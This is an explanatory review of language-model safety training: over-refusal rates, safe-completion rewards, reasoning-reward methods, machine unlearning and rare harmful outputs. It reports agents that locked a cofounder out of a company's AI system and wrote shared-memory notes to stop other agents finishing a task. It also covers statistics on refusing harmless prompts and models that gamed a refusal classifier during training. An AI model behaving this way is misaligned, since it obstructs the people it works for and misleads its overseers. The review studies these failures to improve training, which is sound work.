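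The measured refusal rate also depends heavily on which harmless prompts are used. The model trained on human ratings refused 4.5% of the XSTest prompts but 15.3% of those in the human evaluation, which combined 198 XSTest prompts with real user prompts that a moderation filter had flagged. If it refused XSTest prompts at the same rate both times, it must have refused about 40% of the harmless real ones. A good XSTest score may therefore be a poor guide to how often a model refuses sensitive but legitimate questions from real users.

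Setting the weights by hand led to more over-refusal than fitting them. In tests on a smaller model, the model refused 6.3% of harmless prompts with fitted weights, 9.7% with a simple hand-set scale and 12.3% with that scale multiplied by ten. The share of responses without unsafe content also rose, from 94.5% with fitted weights to 96.2% and 98.6% with the two hand-set scales. (The appendix that lists these figures appears to have two column headings swapped, so the order here follows the main text.) Raising the proportion of dangerous prompts in training had a similar effect, as expected if base rates and penalties are interchangeable.

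The method also depends on a capable grader. The smallest grader judged 44% of the statements correctly and the largest 94%, and models trained with weaker graders refused more harmless prompts. OpenAI's later "safe completions" method grades what the answer contains rather than whether the model refuses or complies.

### Agents that obstructed their users

A chatbot that refuses too readily wastes its user's time, but an agent with access to passwords and files can do more damage. Two posts on the forum LessWrong in November 2026 describe cases where this seems to have happened. Both are anecdotal, and neither measures how common such behaviour is.

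hadad (2026), in *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively*, relays three examples at second hand. In one, AI agents at a startup locked a person out of the company's own AI system for more than 24 hours. In another, agents wrote notes into shared memory files to stop other agents from completing a task. The third involved a safeguard rather than a decision by the model: text about hacking in an attacker's message caused the system to switch to a weaker model that was easier to attack.

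The person locked out was a cofounder of simeon_c (2026), who discusses the case in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad …” Incident*. The post proposes a misuse–misalignment trade-off, in which stronger protection against misuse makes a model less trustworthy around forbidden subjects. It argues that to resist long and skilful attempts to extract forbidden help, a model needs training so intense that it reacts with extreme suspicion to anything near the subject, and that in this state it may act against the person it works for.

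This is a hypothesis, and the lockout alone can't establish it. The agents might have been prone to drastic action on any subject, or they might have misread their instructions. simeon_c proposes three studies:

- Give agents a series of tasks ranging from security work to subjects that have nothing to do with it, and measure how often they act against the user. The prediction is a steep rise near security.
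- Have AI companies estimate how many recent serious cyberattacks used their models. If closed models account for more than half, the post argues, their built-in cyber safeguards should go.
- Compare models with weaker and stronger refusal training, each with filters of varying strictness, on the same tasks.

The last of these would be the best test of the hypothesis. A rise near security in the first study could have another cause, since security tasks often give agents more passwords and permissions to misuse. The second concerns the benefit of safeguards, but the share of successful attacks that used a model doesn't show how many attacks its safeguards prevented. Even so, simeon_c already favours removing most cybersecurity safeguards. For biological weapons, simeon_c would keep the separate filters but drop the training that changes the model's own behaviour.

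hadad draws a different lesson. Refusals are necessary, but an agent should refuse by stopping and telling the user, and only the company that provides it should decide on anything further, such as banning an account. Otherwise, an attacker could plant a suspicious file and let the agent lock out its own user. A false alarm during routine maintenance at a hospital could cut doctors off from patient records.

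The threshold from cost-sensitive learning supports this distinction. Suppose helping with an attack is 99 times as bad as a needless refusal, and a needless lockout is 100 times as bad as a needless refusal. A 1% suspicion then justifies refusing, but locking someone out requires a suspicion of about 50%, and is justified even then only if a lockout prevents more harm than simply stopping.

A reward that searches for refusal phrases would give the same score to an agent that apologises and stops as to one that apologises and then changes the user's password, so it can't teach an agent to prefer the first response. If developers rewarded only the first kind of refusal, and obstruction became rarer without reducing resistance to misuse, the trade-off between the two would be much weaker than simeon_c fears.

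## Grading the answer instead of the refusal

Rewarding refusals works best when every request deserves either a full answer or none. But many sensitive requests are dual-use, meaning the same information could serve a harmless or harmful purpose. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give the example of a request for the battery, current and wire length needed to set off a firework composition from 25 metres away. The user might be preparing a fireworks display or building a bomb.

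o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse dangerous requests, gave full specifications. When a second prompt asked for the same figures but opened with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", o3 refused outright. It had learned to judge what the user seemed to want, and a small change of wording reversed that judgement.

OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5 in August 2025. This training rewards the model according to what its response contains, which the model can control even when it can only guess at the user's purpose. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity to treat a response as unsafe if it would make a harmful act materially easier. The policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example. Stated intent still matters, so someone who announces a plan to blow up a building should get a refusal even if the information is general. OpenAI still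 uses this approach, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on safe completions in general and for agents.

### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

Training begins with a reasoning model that reads the safety policy and writes example responses. Each response is a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, or a refusal that offers alternatives. The model being trained then learns to produce similar reasoning and answers without seeing the policy.

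Reinforcement learning then uses two graders. One gives a safety score s, which is 1 for a response that fully follows the policy, 0 for a severe violation and something in between for a borderline one. The other gives a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1. A response can earn helpfulness directly, by doing the task, or indirectly, by explaining the problem and suggesting safe alternatives. The reward is

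r = h · s

The scores below are invented, but they show how this works for the fireworks request.

| Response | Safety (s) | Helpfulness (h) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance, with a circuit template but no figures | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

GPT-5's actual response fell between the second and third rows. It declined to give figures, pointed to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered a circuit template without numbers.

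When the scores are multiplied rather than added, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation. But a bare refusal also earns almost nothing, so the model has little reason to refuse everything. Credit for indirect help makes caution worthwhile. Suppose a full answer has h = 1 and a probability q of being a severe violation, and is otherwise completely safe. It earns 1 − q on average. If the best safe alternative earns 0.3, the model does better to choose that alternative only when q is above 70%. If the alternative earns 0.6, the threshold falls to 40%.

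Both thresholds are high for a request that might help someone build a weapon. The published formula can't lower them by penalising severe violations more heavily, because the reward never goes below zero. Subtracting points for severe violations would make the model more cautious, but it would also bring back the risk of blanket refusal.

### A matched comparison

To isolate the effect of the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model. They used refusal training for one and safe-completion training for the other, and kept everything else the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, but those products differ in architecture, training data and general ability as well.

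All four models responded four times to each of about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users. Automatic graders sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, and checked the responses against OpenAI's policy. Outside reviewers, who did not see the policy, compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity.

| | Matched pair: refusal training, then safe completion | Products: o3, then GPT-5 Thinking |
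|---|---|---|
| Safety on dual-use prompts | Improved | Up 9 points |
| Safety on malicious prompts | About the same | Up 10 points |
| Responses that reviewers rated safe | 87%, 90% | 85%, 90% |
| Comparisons in which reviewers found the model more helpful | 30%, 53% | 32%, 56% |
| Responses that reviewers rated clearly unsafe | Down 33% | Down 50% |

Only the matched pair isolates the effect of the training method. In that pair, the method had no clear effect on safety for malicious prompts, so much of GPT-5's 10-point gain on those prompts may come from its other improvements. Yuan and colleagues suggest instead that stronger models learn the method better, but this comparison can't test that.

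The graders also scored the helpfulness of safe responses from 1 to 4. In the matched pair, safe-completion training raised the score by more than a point on malicious prompts, but only slightly on benign and dual-use ones. The gain on malicious prompts is large partly because a bare refusal scores 1, while safety advice scores 2 and useful alternatives score 3. The smaller gains are more relevant to people with legitimate questions.

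In one category, malicious prompts about illegal activity, the safe-completion version of the matched pair was slightly less safe than the refusal version. Yuan and colleagues argue that the additional failures were probably mild, because unsafe responses in general became less severe. A separate grader rated the harm in each unsafe response, and safe-completion training shifted the ratings from moderate and high towards low and negligible.

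The pattern was similar on 620 prompts related to biological weapons. The matched models were equally safe, and the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Of the unsafe responses, 42.7% of o3's and 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's were rated as moderate or high harm, but this again compares products, not the matched models.

By contrast, another product comparison found more harmful responses from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in ChatGPT, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group that ran the test, claimed that safe completion was less effective than the earlier refusal system. The test is a reason to check GPT-5's behaviour, but it can't show that the change in training method caused the increase.

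### Grading partial answers

Safe completion depends on graders recognising when a partial answer has left out enough to be safe. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each written in benign, dual-use and malicious versions. They sorted the responses to dual-use prompts by the kind of help each response gave.

| Response to a dual-use prompt | Share of responses | Judged unsafe |
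|---|---|---|
| High-level answer on the requested topic | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

Removing the step-by-step detail was evidently not enough, since a general answer can still reveal a weak point or a useful strategy. But the figures don't prove that switching to a safer task prevents harm, because the models chose how to respond and may have found safer versions mainly for requests that were less dangerous to begin with.

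GPT-5.4 had the highest combined score for safety and helpfulness of the 20 models, but it still gave some unsafe answers. When Uppaal and colleagues showed it the prompts that had led to them and asked what kind of response was appropriate, it often chose a restricted answer or a refusal, so it could recognise the risk but didn't reliably act on it. Across all the models, about a quarter of dual-use prompts received both safe and unsafe responses, depending on which of five phrasings the researchers used.

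The grader was least reliable on dual-use prompts. On a harm scale from 0 to 3, its scores for responses to these prompts averaged 0.71 points below those of human raters, compared with 0.08 points below for both benign and malicious prompts. The check covered only 120 prompts and one model's responses, but a similar bias in a training grader would reward the wrong answers. For example, a detailed reply to the fireworks request with a helpfulness of 0.8 and a true safety score of 0.5 should get a reward of 0.40, less than the 0.54 for the general guidance. If the grader scores the detailed reply's safety at 0.75, that reply gets 0.60 instead, which is more than the general guidance gets.

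Graders can also score partial answers too low. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to rate different responses to sensitive questions. Among the responses that withheld something, people most liked those that gave general information without actionable detail. These caused less than half as much dissatisfaction as flat refusals, yet six reward models often ranked them last. Training with such a reward model would discourage the partial answers that safe completion is meant to produce.

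Those partial answers were deliberately vague and didn't admit to leaving anything out, so a low score may sometimes have been fair. The participants also liked full answers best even when the researchers had asked them to imagine a malicious purpose, so their ratings don't measure safety.

As *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) argues, an attacker can piece together dangerous information from several answers that each look safe. Even with perfect grading, a reward of h · s for each response doesn't account for what the attacker has already learned elsewhere.

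### Separate rewards for reasoning and answer

OpenAI's two graders receive only the final response, not the reasoning the model writes before it. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) adds a separate reward for the reasoning. Kim and Kumar suspect that models refuse harmless requests partly because they avoid the dangerous interpretation in their reasoning instead of examining whether it applies. They gave four open models 1,000 harmful prompts and found that the reasoning rarely explored how to carry out the harm. When it did, the final answer tended to be more harmful.

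Their method, SEAR, builds on an earlier one called TARS. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) introduced TARS, which rewards safe answers to harmful prompts and helpful answers to harmless ones. Early TARS runs used only harmful prompts, and the model began giving short refusals, even to harmless requests. Any refusal earned the maximum safety score, so the model had no need to reason. Adding harmless and ambiguous prompts prevented this.

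On harmful prompts, SEAR gives up to 1 point for a safe answer and up to 0.3 for reasoning that explores the harmful interpretation. The ideal output considers how the request could cause harm, then refuses or answers safely. Kim and Kumar first used GRPO to apply the sum of the two rewards to the whole output.

That causes trouble. In one example, the model samples four outputs for one harmful prompt, and two of them have cautious reasoning and identical scores.

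| Output | Reasoning reward | Answer reward | Advantage from the total | Separate reasoning advantage | Separate answer advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reasoning, safe answer | 0.30 | 1.0 | +1.11 | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| Cautious reasoning, safe answer (two outputs) | 0.05 | 1.0 | +0.26 | −1.00 | +0.58 |
| Harmful reasoning, unsafe answer | 0.30 | 0.2 | −1.62 | +1.00 | −1.73 |

With the total, the two outputs with harmful reasoning have an average advantage of −0.26, because one of them ended in an unsafe answer. Training therefore discourages harmful reasoning overall, although the reward is meant to encourage it.

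The effect reverses once every answer is safe. The totals then differ only because of the reasoning, and GRPO's scaling turns even a tiny difference into a full-sized advantage. If the unsafe answer in the table became safe, both outputs with harmful reasoning would have an advantage of +1 and both cautious outputs would have −1. Training would then discourage the cautious outputs, including their safe answers.

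In Kim and Kumar's run, the answers soon became safe while the reasoning grew steadily more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread through the shared parameters to harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful. The researchers then left out any output whose answer already had full marks for safety. This made the reasoning less harmful, because safer answers in the remaining outputs tended to follow safer reasoning.

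The best possible output is the same whether the rewards are added or kept apart. The problem with adding them is that the total doesn't show which part of the output earned the points. SEAR calculates separate advantages for the reasoning and the answer, as in the last two columns, and applies each only to its own part. In the bottom row, the model learns to keep exploring the harmful interpretation but to answer differently. SEAR also skips updates when the answer's advantage is zero, so that the reasoning reward doesn't drive training on its own once all the answers are safe. With these changes, the reasoning became moderately more harmful, while the answers stayed safe and the model remained helpful on harmless prompts.

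### SEAR against TARS

Kim and Kumar measured how often each model resisted two automated attacks and how often it answered harmless prompts that sound dangerous. They combined the two rates, a and b, into a single score, √((a² + b²)/2). In a separate test, they replaced the start of the model's reasoning with harmful text and scored the safety of its answers to two sets of prompts, ClearHarm and Fortress.

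| Model | Combined score | Answer safety, ClearHarm | Answer safety, Fortress |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARS reward, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.892 | 0.869 | 0.769 |
| Added rewards, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.910 | 0.894 | 0.798 |
| SEAR, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.930 | 0.901 | 0.815 |
| Original TARS, 7 billion parameters | 0.909 | – | – |

The first three rows can be compared directly because they share the same training prompts and starting model. About half of SEAR's gain over the TARS reward came from rewarding harmful reasoning at all, and the rest came when the rewards were separated. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained differently, so its score is weaker evidence about the method.

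The combined score is a weak test of over-refusal, because a model that refused everything and resisted every attack would score 0.71 even though its F1 score would be zero. A higher combined score also doesn't show whether the model became safer, more willing to answer or both. Each of the first three rows describes one model, made by averaging the parameters from four training runs, so the scores don't show how much results would vary if the researchers repeated the whole process.

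SEAR's reasoning can be dangerous. In one published example, the model planned how to obtain intimate photographs and threaten their owner before it refused to help with blackmail. The reward depends only on whether the answer is safe, so a developer would have to hide the reasoning from users, which is impossible if anyone can download the model. Such reasoning could also make it harder to monitor the model for signs of bad intentions.

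Kim and Kumar trained SEAR only at 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind leading chatbots. Larger models without this training also struggled when their reasoning began with harmful text. Qwen3-32B scored 0.752 on ClearHarm and 0.659 on Fortress, so size alone evidently doesn't solve the problem. Whether separate rewards would help a model that large remains untested.

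## Training a model to stop producing particular content

The rewards described so far were given for responses that the model itself wrote. A developer can also start from a fixed text, such as someone's home address or a chapter of a novel, and train the model to be less likely to produce it. This is a common approach to machine unlearning, which aims to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model and leave the rest intact. Developers may do this because of a privacy request, a copyright claim or a fear that the knowledge is dangerous.

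The surest method is to retrain the model without the unwanted texts, known as the forget set, but this takes far too much compute for a large model. Unlearning methods instead adjust the existing model in an attempt to match the result of retraining. Many also use a retain set, a sample of text that the model should still know.

### Why the penalty never runs out

Ordinary training raises the log-probability of each text. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, does the reverse. If p is the model's probability of producing a forbidden text, the method minimises

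loss = ln p

This loss has no minimum, because every tenfold cut in p lowers it by another 2.30. Cutting p from 10% to 1% lowers the loss as much as cutting it from one in a billion to one in ten billion, which no user would notice.

A 1-point penalty on sampled outputs weakens by itself as the unwanted text becomes rare. If the model produces the text with probability p, the penalty's push on the text's log-odds is p(1 − p), the saturation factor from the trivia experiments. Under gradient ascent the push is 1 − p, because the method trains on the text at every step, whether or not the model produces it. At p = 0.5 the two pushes are 0.25 and 0.5, but at p = 0.001 they are about 0.001 and 0.999.

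The harm spreads because a forbidden sentence shares most of its words and grammar with harmless ones. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. They tried to make Llama-2-7B forget 1% of TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. Forgetting was best after six updates and then worsened sharply. In a larger test, the model ended up writing gibberish.

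### A penalty that fades

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), compares p with the original model's probability, p₀:

loss = (2/β) · ln(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by a weight,

W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

which starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes unlikely. A smaller β makes it shrink more slowly, and as β approaches zero the method turns into gradient ascent. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the two compare as follows.

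| p as a fraction of p₀ | Change in gradient-ascent loss | NPO loss | Gradient-ascent weight | NPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 13.86 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1/10 | −2.30 | 11.69 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 1/1,000 | −6.91 | 8.13 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1/10¹⁰ | −23.03 | 1.91 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 1/10²⁰ | −46.05 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.02 |

The weight falls faster than it may seem to, because p is the probability of the whole text. If each of the 50 tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer becomes half as likely, the answer becomes about 10¹⁵ times less likely, and the weight falls to 0.06.

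Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the model away from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while negative preference optimisation (NPO) moves it in proportion to the logarithm of that number. NPO therefore slows down a great deal but, like gradient ascent, never stops moving the model.

### What the models forgot by accident

When Zhang and colleagues tested methods for forgetting 10% of TOFU, only one passed a statistical test of similarity to a retrained model and kept most of the model's other abilities. That method combined NPO with ordinary training on the retain set. Increasing the weight on the retain set also improved forgetting up to a point, perhaps because the model kept the form of a normal answer and lost only the facts.

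NPO alone did much worse on real text. *MUSE* (2024), another benchmark, includes a test of whether a 7-billion-parameter model can forget some BBC news articles while remembering others. The scores below measure how closely the model's answers match the correct ones.

| Method | Knowledge to keep | Knowledge to forget |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.2 | 63.9 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 55.0 | 33.1 |
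| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on the retain set | 27.3 | 31.0 |
| NPO, with training on the retain set | 40.5 | 54.6 |
| Gradient ascent, with a KL anchor on the retain set | 44.8 | 50.2 |
| NPO, with a KL anchor on the retain set | 45.4 | 49.0 |

The researchers stopped each run after the first pass in which retained knowledge fell below the retrained model's 55.0, so the two unaided methods dropped to zero in a single pass through the forget set. NPO's fading weight limits how much each forbidden text can change the model, but nothing in its loss protects the model's knowledge of other texts.

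The retain set prevented total collapse, but the three methods that kept 40 points or more failed to remove much of what they were meant to. They scored about 50, compared with 33 for a retrained model.

### Unlearning in 2026

Newer methods do better on these benchmarks. *BLADE* (2026) reports a test on 1% of TOFU with a 3-billion-parameter model, using a combined score for forgetting, retained knowledge and answer quality. Gradient ascent scored 0.59, NPO 0.64, a newer method called PDU 0.83 and BLADE itself 0.97. This time gradient ascent didn't collapse, and the model kept the retained knowledge but still leaked many of the forbidden facts, so gradient ascent can remove too little as well as too much.

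Rankings also depend on the test. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, scored 0.22 in that comparison, half as much as RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal response to forbidden text. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a different comparison on TOFU, in which SimNPO ranked above RMU once the score included privacy.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) describes a method that partly fixes the lack of a stopping point. It compares each forbidden token with the model's most likely alternatives at that position, and makes the token less likely only while it dominates them. Training ends once few such tokens remain. If the forbidden token has at most a 50% chance at 40 of a text's 50 positions, the chance of reproducing the whole text is at most 0.5⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. This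 limit covers only exact copying, so the model might still reveal the same facts in other words.

Making the removal last remains an unsolved problem. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), most gradient-based methods stop the model from producing the text under normal prompting but may leave the knowledge in its parameters. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that a little further training can restore the removed content, and both BLADE and PDU became less effective when their developers tried one more training pass over the forget set. Suppression may be enough for a company that runs its own chatbot, but it is much less useful for a model that anyone can download and retrain.

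### When probability moves to the wrong response

Another weakness of these losses, as Di Gennaro and colleagues point out, is that they specify what should become less likely but not what the model should do instead. Even a method that specifies a preferred response can shift probability to a different one.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. Write p₊ and p₋ for the trained model's probabilities of the two responses, and add a zero for the original model's. The loss falls as

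ln(p₊/p₀₊) − ln(p₋/p₀₋)

rises. (NPO is DPO without the preferred response.) Only the gap matters. Suppose both responses start at 40%. If the preferred one falls to 20% and the rejected one to 0.2%, the preferred response has gone from equally likely to 100 times as likely, and the loss has improved. But the probability of all other responses has risen from 20% to 79.8%, and the loss takes no account of what they are.

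In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability during training. This is often harmless, as when "Yes" loses probability to "yes". But in one experiment they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", using a single prompt in each run. Averaged over ten prompts, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

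The cause lies in how the network represents words. Suppose it describes each word with two numbers, one for how negative the word is and one for how common it is: (2, 1) for "No", (3, 0) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes". Training moves the network's internal state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (−1, 1). To find each word's change in score, multiply its numbers by that direction and add. "No" changes by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +3. "No" has pulled ahead of "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained on both, because "Never" is the more negative word and training has pushed the model away from negativity. (A real network has thousands of such numbers, and training changes the words' own numbers too.)

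Similarity between the responses therefore helps decide where the lost probability goes.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge preferred refusals to compliance. The models were already fairly cautious, so for more than 70% of prompts both responses were refusals. In those cases, a reward model chose the better one.

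After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Results on new prompts were similar. Penalising the worse of two refusals had made the models more likely to comply. The usual trade-off between safety and usefulness doesn't explain this, because nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness.

Training on only the 5% of pairs whose two responses were least similar in the model's internal representation raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping all the pairs and adding ordinary training on the preferred responses also raised refusal rates, but by less.

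GRPO can have the same problem. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) finds that penalising wrong answers can leave the probability of right ones almost unchanged, or lower it. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) links this to training collapses in search agents. A right and a wrong attempt may contain nearly the same steps, so penalising the wrong one can also make the right one less likely.

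### Rewards for forgetting a person

Researchers can also use GRPO for the unlearning itself. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes to forget ten famous people, one at a time. They wanted the model to answer questions about the person with useful information on the wider subject. For example, it should talk about martial arts in general when asked about the martial art Bruce Lee created.

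They compared four rewards:

- The no-mention reward gives 1 if the response contains none of a list of forbidden words, and 0 otherwise.
- The anti-refusal reward gives 0.4 for avoiding those words, plus up to 0.6 if a classifier also judges that the response is not a refusal.
- The refusal reward is the same classifier's probability that the response is a refusal.
- The rubric reward uses a language model as judge. It gives 1 for a useful answer on the wider subject, 0 for a refusal or a leak, and something in between for weaker answers.

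If the classifier and the judge make no mistakes, the four rewards score typical responses like this.

| Response | No-mention | Anti-refusal | Refusal | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, using forbidden words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reveals the facts in other words | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives useful information on the wider subject | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The no-mention reward gives the same score to a refusal, a useful answer and a disguised leak, so it can't determine which of them the model will learn. The anti-refusal reward rules out the refusal but still scores the useful answer and the disguised leak the same. Only the rubric scores the useful answer above both of the others.

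The training results largely follow this table. The figures below are medians across the ten people for the 3-billion-parameter model, on questions that weren't in its training data. Before training, nearly every response revealed facts about the person. The last column gives the change in score on RWKU, a standard unlearning benchmark, where a larger drop means more forgetting.

| Reward | Useful on the wider subject | Revealed facts | Refused or avoided the question | Change in RWKU forget score |
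|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-mention | 60.0% | 32.5% | 73.3% | −0.316 |
| Anti-refusal | 95.0% | 45.0% | 32.5% | −0.217 |
| Refusal | 6.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% | −0.261 |
| Rubric | 98.3% | 1.7% | 82.5% | −0.218 |

One response can count in several columns. For example, an answer about martial arts in general counts as avoiding the question about Bruce Lee, which is why the rubric model's avoidance figure is high.

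The no-mention model got the best forgetting score on the RWKU benchmark, although it still revealed facts in about a third of its responses. The anti-refusal and rubric models scored almost the same as each other, although one leaked far more often. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the refusal reward cut leaks from nearly all responses to 6.7%, but the benchmark score changed by only −0.036. A developer who relied on this score couldn't tell a model that refuses everything from one that answers usefully.

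Results under the no-mention reward varied with model size. The two smallest models refused or avoided about 99% of questions and were almost never useful, which amounts to blanket suppression on the chosen subject. The largest model was useful 95.8% of the time but revealed facts in half of its responses. One would expect this if a model's existing tendencies determine which behaviour it learns under this reward.

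Some models also exploited the refusal classifier. One trained with the anti-refusal reward answered a question about Karl Marx with paragraphs about its guidelines, which the classifier didn't label as a refusal. Another, trained with the refusal reward, answered a question about Marlon Brando's acting with "This method is transformative", which the classifier labelled as a refusal.

### Choosing the replacement

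A good reward is of little use if the model never tries the intended response. Without preparation, the smallest model learned from the rubric reward for five of the ten people, and the largest, which almost always answered the question directly, learned for none. Balbastre and colleagues therefore first trained each model on examples of the wider-subject answers until at least a tenth of its samples earned full marks. The models still leaked in 55–98% of responses after this step, but the rubric reward could then work for all ten people at every size. The results in the tables come from models prepared this way, which favours the rubric because the examples showed exactly the behaviour it rewards. Each person and setting also had only one training run.

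Developers therefore have to specify the replacement, in the examples as well as the reward, and the best choice depends on the use. Retraining without the data, the usual standard for unlearning, would produce a model that has no information about the person and may well invent an answer. On TOFU, NPO with a retain set also produced fluent but false statements about the forgotten authors. That may be acceptable for a privacy test, but it conflicts with penalising invented facts. Training the model to say "I don't know" avoids the false statements, but Zhang and colleagues found that the model then gave this reply to common-sense questions too.

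The models may also have started giving wider-subject answers to ordinary questions. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the largest model scored 0.43 after the preparatory examples and 0.33 after training with the rubric reward. Scores fell at all four model sizes. Balbastre and colleagues used only questions about the person in this stage, so the reward never favoured a direct answer to anything else. The obvious next test would be to add ordinary questions and reward direct answers to them.

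## Reducing outputs that occur once in a million

A penalty can't directly remove an output that training never samples. Suppose one output in a million is bad. A batch of 4,096 outputs has about a 0.4% chance of containing a bad one, and a thousand batches contain about four bad outputs in total. Batches without a bad output can reduce the fault only indirectly, by making similar outputs less likely.

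Bad outputs become harder to reduce as training succeeds. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that a model which produces fewer bad outputs also receives fewer corrections. If a model answers two billion requests a day, a rate of one in a million still means 2,000 bad outputs a day.

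A larger penalty doesn't provide more examples of the bad output to train on. With a penalty of 1 point, a single bad output lowers the average reward of its batch by 0.00024 points. With a penalty of 10,000, it lowers the average by 2.4 points, which could outweigh everything else in the batch, but 99.6% of batches contain no bad output and are unaffected. The penalty's standard deviation from batch to batch is about 16 times its average at either size, so raising the penalty increases the noise in proportion to the signal.

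GRPO's scaling limits the size of these jumps. But when one output in a group is heavily penalised, all the others get nearly the same advantage, whether they are excellent or mediocre.

### Searching for bad outputs

Ordinary safety tests also miss rare outputs because they usually sample one or a few responses to each prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 plainly harmful requests. They first generated one response to each by choosing the most likely token at every step, and then sampled 10,000 responses at random.

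| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one try | Requests with at least one, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this rise may come from errors by the automatic judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response to 63% of requests even if every response were harmless.

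Taking 10,000 samples for every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful outputs more likely, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the change. Each harmful output counts as

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe model

Suppose a harmful output has a probability of one in 10,000 under the original model and one in ten under the unsafe one. In 500 samples from the unsafe model, it appears about 50 times, and each appearance counts as 0.001, the ratio of the two probabilities. The estimate for the original model is then 50 · 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000, which is correct. In 500 samples from the original model, the output would have only a 5% chance of appearing at all. In tests, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

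### Training on what the search finds

Zhao and colleagues use a similar search during training. Their method, RePULSe, trains two models at once. One is the policy that the developer wants to improve. The other, called the proposal, can start as a copy of the policy and learns to produce low-reward outputs.

The proposal's target multiplies the policy's probability of each output by e^(−b · reward), then rescales. The best policy under a KL anchor has the same form, except that it favours high rewards. Suppose a bad output has a probability of one in a million and a reward of −5, and everything else has a reward of 2. With b = 2, the bad output's share of the target is

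0.000001 · e¹⁰ / (0.000001 · e¹⁰ + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.022 / (0.022 + 0.018) ≈ 55%

A perfect proposal would therefore find it in about half of its samples. Because the formula includes the policy's own probabilities, the search also favours bad outputs that the policy might produce over gibberish that it never would.

In practice, the proposal only approximates this target, so RePULSe gives less weight to outputs that the proposal draws too often. Suppose two bad outputs, X and Y, should be equally common, but the proposal draws X four times as often. In a sample of four Xs and one Y, each X gets a weight of 0.125 and Y gets 0.5, so the four Xs together count as much as the one Y. A harmless output in the sample usually gets little weight because its reward is high.

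The policy then learns from two sets of samples. Its own samples provide an ordinary reinforcement learning update. The proposal's weighted samples provide an extra loss,

a · (weighted average of ln p)

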